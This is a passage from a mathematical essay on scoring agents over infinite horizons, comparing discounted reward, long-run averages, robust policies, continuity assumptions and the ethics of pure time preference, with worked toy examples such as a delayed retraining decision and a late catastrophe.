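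With a safe function, an evaluator's upper bounds on the score converge to the true score, as in the earlier existence proof, but the evaluator can't tell how close they are. For *never pressed*, the upper bound stays at 1 until a press, then drops to 0. A co-safe function gives lower bounds instead. Safety is more useful than co-safety for choosing a policy because, of the two, only safety guarantees that a best policy exists when the function is bounded.

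We can turn any value function into a safe one by giving each history the limit of the highest values still possible after each of its prefixes. Henzinger and colleagues call the result the safety closure and prove that it raises values as little as possible. But the change can defeat the purpose of the original function. For *late button*, it only raises the value of the history in which the agent never presses, from 0 to 1. The agent now has a best policy, which is never to press.

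If a value function fails continuity by only a small amount, a cutoff still exists for larger tolerances. Henzinger and colleagues define approximate safety, which allows the upper limits to settle as much as α above the true value. If the lower limits settle at most β below it, the earlier proof about unsettled prefixes gives a cutoff for every tolerance above α + β. Suppose the value is 99% discounted reward, with g = 0.99 and weights that sum to 1, and 1% *never pressed*. Then w(n) is at most 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.01, so 458 steps are enough for a tolerance of 0.02, but no number of steps is enough for a tolerance of 0.01.

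### Using the long-run average

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) uses long-run average reward as the objective for agents that must keep adapting throughout a long life. This objective rewards lasting performance, so an agent loses nothing by forgetting information that will never be useful again.

The drawback of using the long-run average is that no finite prefix affects it. Suppose one agent earns 1 at every step, and another earns 0 for a million steps and 1 from then on. The second agent's average is 0 after a million steps, 0.99 after a hundred million, and 1 in the limit, so the two agents have the same value. Even infinitely many failures can leave the long-run average unchanged. An agent that earns 0 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 1 at every other step, fails only 20 times in its first million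 steps, and its long-run average is also 1.

When the average reward does not converge, an agent's score can depend on whether we take the expectation or the lower limit first. Kumar and colleagues take the expected average reward over T steps and then its lower limit as T grows, whereas the earlier definition scores each history by the lower limit of its own average reward. Consider the earlier sequence of ones and zeros in blocks that double in length, and a second sequence with the ones and zeros swapped. The average reward of each has a lower limit of 1/3. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between them, its expected reward is 1/2 at every step, so it scores 1/2 under Kumar and colleagues' definition and 1/3 under the earlier one.

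### When patience leads to a single answer

A very patient discounted value often agrees with the long-run average. If Aₜ is the average of the first t rewards, then

(1 − g)(r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + …) = (1 − g)²(A₁ + 2g·A₂ + 3g²·A₃ + …)

The weights on the right sum to 1, and they move towards later averages as g approaches 1. So if the averages converge, the discounted value converges to the same limit. When rewards are bounded, the converse also holds.

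But the best achievable values can differ, because the agent can choose a different policy for each run length or discount factor. Suppose an agent receives no reward until it presses a button, then receives a reward of 1 per step for as many steps as it waited, and nothing after that.

- In a run of known length T, it does best to wait for half the run, which gives an average of 1/2.
- With discounting, waiting n steps is worth gⁿ − g²ⁿ, which is at most 1/4. For g = 0.99, waiting 69 steps comes very close to this.
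- The long-run average is 0 under every policy, because the pay always stops.

According to Renault (2008), in *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming*, Lehrer and Sorin showed in 1992 that the first two limits must agree if either converges uniformly over all starting states. That condition fails here because an agent that has already waited k steps can earn 1 on each of the next k steps. However large T is, some starting states still give an average of 1 instead of 1/2.

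Even when the two limits agree, the agent may need to know the run length to reach them. A problem has a *uniform value* v if the best averages converge to v and, for every tolerance, a single policy comes within that tolerance of v in every sufficiently long run. The agent can then act well without knowing when the run will end.

Monderer and Sorin (1993), in *Asymptotic Properties in Dynamic Programming*, construct a problem in which the best averages converge uniformly but no uniform value exists. We can picture it as a choice of projects. A project of length n gives no reward for a small initial fraction of its length, then almost 1 per step until it ends. Each project also lowers the rewards of all later ones, but longer projects lower them less. If the agent knows the run will last T steps, it can choose one project of length T and average almost 1.

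An agent that runs forever has to keep starting new projects. To keep the reward cuts from adding up to more than 1, it must choose projects that grow very quickly in length. Eventually the unrewarded start of a new project lasts much longer than everything before it, and the average reward falls close to 0. Monderer and Sorin chose the numbers so that no policy, even a randomized one, can keep its expected average above any fixed positive level. The best long-run average is therefore 0, even though the best average for a known run length approaches 1 as the run gets longer.

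Their construction has infinitely many projects and infinitely many states. Renault proves that a uniform value always exists when the number of states is finite, even if there are infinitely many actions. The same holds when the agent cannot fully observe the state, provided it can randomize. Long-run averages are therefore much less dangerous for an evaluator with a finite model of the environment than these examples suggest.

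With finitely many states and actions, it is also possible to choose a policy that accounts for the early steps the long-run average ignores. Renault credits Blackwell with proving in 1962 that, in this case, a single policy is exactly optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. For example, suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and may retrain once, going unpaid for ten steps and then earning 1 per step forever. The long-run average is 1 whether the agent retrains at step 1 or at step one million. But retraining at step 1 is the only optimal policy for every discount factor above 0.933, the tenth root of 0.5.

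Blackwell's condition breaks the tie between the agent that fails for a million steps and the one that never fails, because the second is better for every g below 1. But the condition does not give a cutoff. If retraining took a million steps instead of ten, it would be worthwhile only for g above about 0.9999993, and an evaluator could watch for a million steps without seeing any benefit.

### A policy that suits every patient valuation

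Discount factors are only one way to describe patience. Neyman (2023), in *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs*, starts from a time-value-of-money principle that one stream of payoffs is worth at least as much as another if its running total is never lower. A valuation is a function on bounded streams that obeys this principle, assigns the value 1 to a payoff of 1 at every step, and values the sum of two streams at the sum of their values.

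Neyman shows that every valuation is a weighted average of an impatient valuation and a patient one. An impatient valuation gives each step a weight, and the weights never increase and sum to 1. It is continuous, so it passes the evaluator's test. A patient valuation does not depend on any finite prefix, and its value always lies between the lower and upper limits of the running average.

The lower limit of the average is not a valuation because it is not additive. It assigns 1/3 to each of the two block sequences but 1 to their sum, which equals 1 at every step. A patient valuation must give the two sequences values that add up to 1, and Neyman's conditions do not determine how to divide that total between them.

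Neyman defines a robust policy for an agent that is uncertain about the valuation. The policy must come within a tolerance e of the best achievable value under every valuation close to a given one, and the best achievable value must vary by no more than e among these valuations. Two valuations are close if they give nearly the same weights to each of the first several steps. All very patient valuations are therefore close to one another, whether they use discounting, a long average or something else.

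In the retraining example, retraining at step 1 is worth 1 minus the total weight of the first ten steps. If that weight is at most 0.01, the policy is within 0.01 of the highest possible value, whatever the later weights are. So the evaluator doesn't have to choose a discount factor, or even use discounting.

Neyman proves that when there are finitely many states and actions, every valuation and tolerance has a robust policy. For each tolerance, there is also a finite list of policies that contains a robust one for every valuation. This could be useful to an evaluator who must recommend a policy before people agree on how patient to be.

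The principle about running totals is essential. Suppose an agent must choose at the start between earning 1 at every odd step and earning 1 at every even step, and earns 0 at all other steps. Without the principle, one rule could depend only on distant odd steps and another only on distant even steps. Both rules give each step zero weight, so they count as close. But each policy is worth 1 under one rule and 0 under the other, and tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees only 1/2. The principle prevents this by making both streams worth 1/2 to a patient valuation.

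A robust policy may still waste time early on. For example, retraining at step 1,000 is also nearly best for any valuation that gives very little weight to the first 1,009 steps. In the example where the reward lasts as long as the wait, no robust policy exists for patient valuations and small tolerances, because the best value is 1/2 for a long average and 0 in the limit. Neyman's existence theorem does not apply there because the environment has infinitely many states.

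### Keeping a separate term for the limit

An evaluator who cares about both early steps and the endless future can give each its own term:

U = (1 − a) × discounted reward + a × long-run average

Here a is between 0 and 1, and the discount weights sum to 1. Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a criterion of this general form in 1996, so that neither the present nor the distant future would alone determine every comparison. Neyman suggests that such mixtures are useful for problems like global warming.

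The second term prevents the remaining spread from falling below a. If rewards can take any value from 0 to 1, the spread is w(n) = (1 − a)gⁿ + a. With a = 0.2, an evaluator cannot narrow the value to a range smaller than 0.2, however long the run.

A best policy may also disappear, even with finitely many states and actions. In the retraining example, let g = 0.9 and a = 0.2. Retraining at step n is worth

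0.6 − 0.121 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

and never retraining is worth 0.5.

| Retrain at step | Discounted reward | Long-run average | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.349 | 1 | 0.479 |
| 21 | 0.482 | 1 | 0.585 |
| 51 | 0.499 | 1 | 0.599 |
| never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At this discount factor, the ten steps without reward lose more discounted value than the later gains add, so the discounted term favours delay. The long-run average depends only on whether the agent ever retrains. Retraining one step later is therefore always better, as in *late button*, and no policy reaches 0.6. The mixture has no best policy, even though each term has one when used alone. An agent that commits to retraining at step 51 still comes within 0.001 of 0.6.

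Replacing the limit with a discounted sum whose discount factor is close to 1 restores continuity. If the second term uses a discount factor of 0.999999, retraining at step 113 is best, and the cutoff for a tolerance of 0.01 is about three million steps. The discounted sum is probably a better choice than the limit for an evaluator who can name a time scale, however large.

### Treating the distant future as one lump

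Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, start by observing that people can't tell a pile of a billion dollar bills from a pile of a billion and one. They use an alternative set theory that contains "huge" whole numbers, which are larger than every number that counts as finite. Their games have a huge number of rounds. Players can distinguish rounds finitely far from the start or the end, but all the rounds in between look the same and form a single lump with their combined weight.

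The total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the near rounds, the lump and the rounds near the end. With a discount factor noticeably below 1, the lump's weight is too small to distinguish from zero, so the result is ordinary discounting. Without discounting, the lump's weight is huge.

The undiscounted version supports cooperation in some games with a last round. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. Each would rather stop now than continue and have the other stop next, so by backward induction the first player stops at once. Sakahara and Sato show that continuing can be an equilibrium when it earns both players a huge total, because neither can notice the extra gain from stopping.

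This rule makes it easy for a best policy to exist, but often only because many policies tie. In the retraining example, an agent that never retrains earns 0.5 per round over a huge number of rounds, and one that retrains earns 1 per round. Both totals are huge, so the rule counts them as equal, although even the long-run average distinguishes the two agents. A lump with an intermediate weight would avoid this tie, but it would act much like the limit term in the mixture above and could again leave the agent without a best policy.

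| Failure | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is coherent but no program can score every history | Assign utilities to events | The estimate depends on prior beliefs and may still be uncomputable |
| A finite run can settle the goal in only one direction | Accept safety or co-safety alone | The other answer needs a proof about the agent |
| Distant outcomes can change the value by a small fixed amount | Use a larger tolerance | No cutoff exists for smaller tolerances |
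| Any fixed discounting neglects lasting performance | Use the long-run average | Every finite prefix becomes irrelevant |
| Policies tie on the long-run average | Require the best policy for all discount factors near 1 | Existence is guaranteed only with finitely many states and actions, and there is no cutoff |
| The right degree of patience is unknown | Choose a robust policy | It may waste early steps, and may not exist with infinitely many states |
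| Both the early steps and the limit matter | Add a separate limit term | The spread never falls below that term's weight, and a best policy may not exist |
| Distant rounds are impossible to tell apart | Treat them as one lump | The lump has no effect with discounting, and huge totals tie without it |

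## Deciding whether the distant future should count for little

A value function can pass every test and still give the distant future less weight than it deserves. Discounted reward with g = 0.99 is continuous and has a best policy in every environment, but neither property justifies counting a reward at step 1,000 about 23,000 times less than the same reward at step 1. People who defend such weights usually argue that the agent or its world may not last that long, that late outcomes may be too hard to predict or influence, or that later good may matter less in itself, which philosophers and economists call pure time preference.

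### Facts about the world and judgements of value

If an agent has a 1% chance of ending after each step, it reaches step t with probability 0.99ᵗ⁻¹. As in repeated games that end at random, this gives rewards the same weights as discounting with g = 0.99, so both rank policies identically. But evidence that the agent will last longer than expected could correct the 1% figure, while giving no reason to revise a time preference, which is a value judgement.

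Modeling the risk of ending as part of the environment and building it into the value function give different results when the agent can change that risk. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step. If the risk is in the environment, halving it from 1% to 0.5% per step doubles the agent's expected total from 100 to 200. If the 1% is instead built into the value function and the agent is treated as immortal, the same precaution adds no value. A risk that the agent can affect should therefore be modeled as part of the environment.

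Uncertainty about the risk also raises the probability of reaching distant steps. If the risk per step is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the agent reaches step 1,000 with probability 0.45. Using the average risk of 0.505% at every step would give only 0.006. And if the agent has some chance of lasting forever, its probability of reaching step t never falls below that chance. The probabilities then have an infinite sum, so doubts about survival cannot by themselves justify weights with a finite sum.

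How hard the future is to predict is also a fact about the world. If no one can foresee how an agent's choice now will affect step 1,000, its policies have nearly the same expected reward at that step, and the step hardly affects the comparison between them even at full weight. Lowering the step's weight as well counts the uncertainty twice. It also gives less weight to late effects that are easy to foresee, such as the loss of something irreplaceable.

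Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit made a similar argument in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). Later effects are often less certain, but uncertainty tracks time only roughly, so they argue that we should account for uncertainty directly. Effects on distant places are also often harder to predict, but nobody concludes that people matter less the farther away they are.

Researchers also discount for convenience, because a sum of rewards may not converge without discounting or a last step. That is a good reason to study discounted agents, but it is irrelevant to whether late outcomes matter.

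### What the choice of distance assumes

The distance between histories used so far depends only on how many opening steps they share. This choice builds in an assumption about late rewards, which we can see by looking at rewards alone. A stream is an infinite list of rewards, each from 0 to 1. Consider the stream with a reward of 1 at step n and 0 everywhere else. As n grows, this stream converges to the stream of all zeros, so a continuous value function must give a single reward almost no value if it comes late enough.

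We could instead define the distance between two streams as the largest difference between their rewards at any one step. Each single-reward stream is then at distance 1 from the all-zero stream, however late its reward comes. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026) use this example in *Future-blindness and the product topology* to show that using this distance does not require neglecting the distant future.

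Long-run average reward is continuous under this distance. If no reward changes by more than c, no running average changes by more than c, and neither does the lower limit of those averages. Discounted reward with weights that sum to 1 is continuous for the same reason. So this kind of continuity allows both discounted reward, which gives the distant future almost no weight, and long-run average reward, which depends only on the distant future.

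*Ordering infinite utility streams* (Alcantud and Dubey, 2016) describes four distances that economists use. The middle columns of the table show how far each of two streams is from the stream of all zeros.

| Distance between two streams | Reward of 1 at step 1,000 only | Reward of 0.001 at every step | Long-run average continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product: the sum of the differences, with the one at step n divided by 2ⁿ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.001 | no |
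| Campbell: 1 divided by the number of the first step that differs | 0.001 | 1 | no |
| Sup: the largest difference at any step | 1 | 0.001 | yes |
| Svensson: the sum of all differences, up to a maximum of 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Campbell's distance gives the same notion of closeness as counting shared opening steps.

Switching to the sup distance means the space of streams is no longer compact, because the single-reward streams are all at distance 1 from one another and no subsequence of them converges. The proof that a best policy exists depended on compactness. If only finitely many rewards are possible, there is a second problem, because two different streams can never be closer than the smallest gap between rewards. Every value function is then continuous, including *late button*, so the continuity condition guarantees nothing.

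Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, calls continuity "manipulable" for this reason. Andrade and colleagues quote Lars-Gunnar Svensson's 1980 remark that a continuity assumption about infinite streams "also reflects a value judgement". Both seem right, because an evaluator who adopts continuity to make the mathematics work has also accepted that sufficiently late steps hardly matter.

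### Notions of closeness that build in myopia

Brown and Lewis (1981), in *Myopic Economic Agents*, studied which notions of closeness make every continuous preference neglect the distant future. They call a preference myopic if, whenever it ranks stream x above stream y, it still does so after we improve y by adding any fixed bounded stream z from a late enough step onwards.

The theorem covers notions of closeness that come from measures of a stream's size. Under each measure, doubling a stream doubles its size, and the size of a sum of streams is at most the sum of their sizes. The tail of a stream is the stream with its first n rewards replaced by 0. All continuous preferences are myopic exactly when the tail of every stream shrinks to size zero as n grows, under every measure in use.

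Andrade and colleagues adapt the proof. Suppose that tails shrink to zero. If we add only the tail of z to y, the improved streams approach y as the tail starts later. If every one of these streams were at least as good as x, continuity would make y at least as good as x, which contradicts the original ranking of x above y.

Suppose that every continuous preference is myopic, and consider the preference for streams of larger size. It ranks any stream of size e above the stream of all zeros. By myopia, it must also rank that stream above a late enough tail of z, so the tail's size is below e. Scaling the stream down makes e as small as we like, so the tail's size shrinks to zero as it starts later.

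The Mackey topology is the finest notion of closeness that meets this requirement, meaning that it allows the most preferences to count as continuous. Economists had already used it in proofs about markets. A linear value function is continuous under it exactly when it is a weighted sum of rewards whose weights have a finite total.

Under the product distance, continuous preferences neglect the distant future more strongly, a property Andrade and colleagues call eventual blindness. An eventually blind preference for x over y survives any addition to y that comes late enough, even if the addition grows the later it comes. Discounting alone does not guarantee this when rewards can be arbitrarily large. If step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, a bonus of 2ᵏ at every step after k is worth exactly 1, however large k is. Andrade and colleagues prove that the product topology is the finest of its kind under which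 every continuous preference is eventually blind. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no bonus can grow in this way, so the distinction disappears.

Part of the interest in myopia came from the theory of markets. *Myopic Topologies on General Commodity Spaces* (Raut, 1986) extends a theorem by Aloisio Araujo, who showed that a market may have no equilibrium without myopia. Suppose two traders start with the same supply of goods at every step. One cares only about the long run, and the other discounts. The goods at any single step are worthless to the patient trader and valuable to the other, so any efficient trade gives them to the trader who discounts. Since this holds at every step, the patient trader ends up with nothing and would have done better not to trade. The example shows why economists need myopia for their theorems, but it doesn't give the patient trader a reason to care less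 about the long run.

### Impatience from other axioms

Impatience can also follow from axioms that do not mention it. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived it for broad classes of consumption programmes from a few simple postulates. Lauwers gives a 1972 version of the theorem, which applies five axioms to rankings of all bounded streams and uses the sup distance.

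- **Continuity.** A small enough change at every step cannot reverse a strict ranking.
- **Sensitivity.** Changing only the first step sometimes makes a stream better or worse.
- **Independence.** If two streams differ only at the first step, only at the first two, or only after the first, their ranking does not depend on what they share.
- **Stationarity.** If two streams have the same first step, removing it and moving everything else one step earlier does not change their ranking.
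- **Monotonicity.** A stream that is at least as good at every step is at least as good overall.

Any ranking that satisfies all five is the ranking by

u(x₁) + α·u(x₂) + α²·u(x₃) + …

for some continuous function u that never decreases and some α strictly between 0 and 1.

In outline, independence lets us write the value as a sum with a separate function for each step, and stationarity makes each function α times the one before. Continuity then rules out an α of 1 or more. To see why, suppose α = 1 and u(x) = x. Any positive reward c, repeated at every step, then beats a single reward of 1 at step 1, because the repeated rewards add up to more than 1 after slightly more than 1/c steps. As c falls to zero, the streams of small rewards approach all zeros. By continuity, all zeros would be at least as good as the single reward, which is false.

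The impatience here comes from the axioms in combination, since the sup distance does not neglect late steps. An evaluator who wants to avoid impatience has to drop one of the axioms. Long-run average reward violates sensitivity. Weights of 1/(t(t + 1)) satisfy sensitivity but violate stationarity, and they still favour early steps.

HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* treats sensitivity as partly an ethical condition. Suppose that starving the first generation to death would raise consumption for every later generation. A planner who considers one generation negligible among infinitely many would approve. Sensitivity prevents the planner from treating the first generation as negligible.

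### The clash with equal treatment

Diamond (1965) analysed the problem under both the product topology and the sup distance in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*. One result is that no complete ranking of streams can be continuous in the sup distance and also satisfy equal treatment and strong Pareto. Lauwers says Diamond attributes this result to Menahem Yaari. Equal treatment requires that swapping the rewards at two steps makes a stream neither better nor worse. Strong Pareto requires that raising the reward at one step, without lowering any other, makes a stream better.

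The clash between continuity and equal treatment of all steps is easiest to see when streams count as close if they share many opening steps. Equal treatment gives the same value to every stream with a single reward of 1 and zeros elsewhere. As that reward moves later, the streams converge to the all-zero stream, so by continuity they have the same value as the all-zero stream. The same is true of streams with any finite number of rewards, because we can move those rewards later and later without changing the value. Every stream is the limit of streams that keep its first n rewards and then have only zeros, so a continuous value function that treats all steps equally must give every stream the same value.

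For the sup distance, take a stream in which 0, 1 and every fraction between them appear at some step. Pick eleven steps with the rewards 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Move the 1 to the step that had 0, and move each other reward to the step that had the next higher one. One step gains 1, and ten steps each lose 0.1. The new stream is exactly as good as the old one, by equal treatment.

We can do the same with 101 steps and losses of 0.01, or with 1,001 steps and losses of 0.001, always giving the 1 to the same step. The rearranged streams approach the original stream with that step's 0 raised to 1. By continuity, this improved stream is no better than the original, which contradicts strong Pareto.

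The argument works because many tiny losses are negligible under the sup distance, even though they always add up to 1. Svensson's distance adds them up, so the rearranged streams stay at distance 1 from the improved one and the contradiction disappears. Svensson proved that some complete ranking satisfies strong Pareto and equal treatment and is continuous under this distance. But the proof uses the axiom of choice, and Lauwers and William Zame later showed that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly. An evaluator who insists on equal treatment and strong Pareto must therefore leave some pairs of streams unranked.

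### The ethical dispute

Many philosophers and economists reject pure time preference. Lauwers quotes Henry Sidgwick's view that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible in 1928, although he used a discount rate in some of his own work. Cowen and Parfit ask us to imagine dying of cancer at twenty-one because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. With g = 0.99 per year, one death now counts as much as about 23,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

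The best-known defence of discounting is that treating all generations equally would require too much sacrifice from the present one. Kenneth Arrow considered an investment in which the first generation gives up a finite amount and every later generation benefits, forever. Without discounting, the total gain exceeds any finite loss, so the first generation should give up almost everything. With a discount factor of g = 0.99, giving up 1 now is worthwhile only if the gain at each later step is more than about 0.0101.

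Koopmans admitted to an ethical preference for treating generations equally but thought the mathematics ruled this out. Discounting may deny distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption because providing it would require too much sacrifice from the present generation. He called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

Arrow's example is a strong argument against unlimited sacrifice, but a weaker one for discounting. Cowen and Parfit reply that we can directly limit how much any generation must give up, which would protect the first generation without making later deaths count for less. Lauwers adds that the defence of discounting assumes later generations will be at least as well off, and describes a forest for which this assumption fails.

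Generations can use the forest lightly forever and get 0.25 each. Or n generations can get 0.1 each while the forest expands, and the next n can cut it down and get 1 each, leaving 0 for everyone after them. If g = 0.99 and the weights sum to 1, the second plan is best with n = 79, when it is worth about 0.3025. Light use is worth 0.25, so destroying the forest has the higher discounted value.

Making the planner more patient only delays the forest's destruction. With g = 0.999999, the best plan is to wait about 800,000 steps before destroying the forest, and the plan's value is still about 0.3025. Ranking plans by *long-run average reward* saves the forest, because every plan that destroys it has an average of 0.

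Another defence applies when an agent's rewards are money or other resources that can be saved at no cost. Neyman considers it natural to prefer such payoffs earlier, because the recipient can always keep them until later. Early rewards are then at least as useful as late ones. This defence doesn't apply to rewards that stand for someone's welfare, since nobody can store a day without pain and use it later.

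### An infinite future without discounting

An evaluator who rejects pure time preference may face infinite totals. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, examine how this affects longtermism, the view that the moral value of our actions depends mainly on their effects on the far future. A common argument for longtermism relies on adding up value across all people and times with equal weight. If the future contains infinite value whatever we do, no action changes the total, not even saving a life. Even a world with a value of 2 at every location has the same total as one with a value of 1 at every location.

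Exponential discounting makes the totals finite, but it also removes much of the support for longtermism. Tarsney and Wilkinson prefer to compare outcomes by adding up the differences between them. Applied to streams, their principle ranks one above another if the differences at each step, first minus second, have a sum that is positive or grows without limit, whatever order we add them in. For example, the streams 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …, both continuing with ones forever, have infinite totals. But the differences are −1, 1, 1 and then zeros, which add up to 1, so the first stream is better.

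The principle extends to uncertain outcomes by weighting each possible value by its probability. Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that if we can predictably affect only a finite part of an infinite world, we can reason as if only that part existed. An evaluator could use this to compare agents whose rewards differ at finitely many steps, without discounting.

The principle provides much less than a value function does. It does not rank a reward of 1 at every odd step against a reward of 1 at every even step, because the differences alternate forever and have no definite sum. It also gives no cutoff, because however long an evaluator watches two agents, later differences could reverse the ranking.

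Permanent effects raise a further difficulty. If one outcome has a reward of 1 forever and another has 0 from some step onwards, the differences in reward add up to infinity. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the loss then outweighs any finite sacrifice. Tarsney and Wilkinson think our actions are unlikely to have infinite effects that we can predict. They accept that the remaining possibility creates serious unresolved problems for comparing infinite worlds and for longtermism.

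### A catastrophe at step 1,000

Suppose g = 0.99, the weights sum to 1, and a catastrophe makes every reward from step 1,000 onward zero. Those steps have a total weight of 0.99⁹⁹⁹, so the catastrophe lowers the value by at most about 0.00004.

Suppose a careful agent earns 0.99 at step 1 and 1 at every later step, while a reckless agent earns 1 at each of the first 999 steps and then causes the catastrophe. The careful agent's value is 0.9999 and the reckless agent's is about 0.99996. The reckless agent ranks higher because an extra 0.01 at step 1 outweighs everything from step 1,000 onwards. An evaluator who stops at the 1% cutoff of 459 steps never sees the catastrophe.

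Whether to accept this depends on what the 0.99 stands for. If it stands for a 1% risk at each step that the run ends from causes outside the agent's control, fewer than one run in 20,000 reaches step 1,000, so the small loss is correct. But the risk estimate has to be accurate. If the real risk is 0.01%, about 90% of runs reach step 1,000 and the catastrophe destroys about 90% of the expected total reward.

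The difficulty of prediction cannot justify the 0.99 here, since the catastrophe is certain. An evaluator who is less sure should instead multiply the loss by the probability of the catastrophe. The only remaining justification is pure time preference, and an evaluator who relies on it has to accept that a 1% better first step is worth permanent ruin later. Anyone who finds that hard to accept, as most people probably would, should change the value function.

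The simplest change is to raise g, but this only moves the problem further into the future. At g ≈ 0.9993, a catastrophe at step 1,000 can reduce the value by up to half, and the 1% cutoff rises to 6,638 steps. A catastrophe at step 10,000, however, reduces the value by at most about 0.001.

No continuous value function can fully solve this problem, because the loss from a permanent catastrophe must shrink to zero as the catastrophe comes later. An evaluator who thinks such a catastrophe lowers value by at least 0.1 whenever it happens must use a discontinuous value function.

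The evaluator can give up full continuity but keep upper semicontinuity by giving discounted reward a weight of 0.9 and adding 0.1 if the catastrophe never happens. The careful agent then has a value of 0.99991 and the reckless one about 0.89996. The added term is upper semicontinuous, like *never pressed*, so the new function is too, and a best policy exists in every environment.

This requires a catastrophe that an observer can recognize when it happens, such as an explosion. A condition like "the rewards never recover" would not work, because a recovery could always come later and the term would behave like *ever pressed*. Even with a recognizable event, no finite run without a catastrophe can settle the extra 0.1, so the evaluator has to judge that risk from how the agent works.
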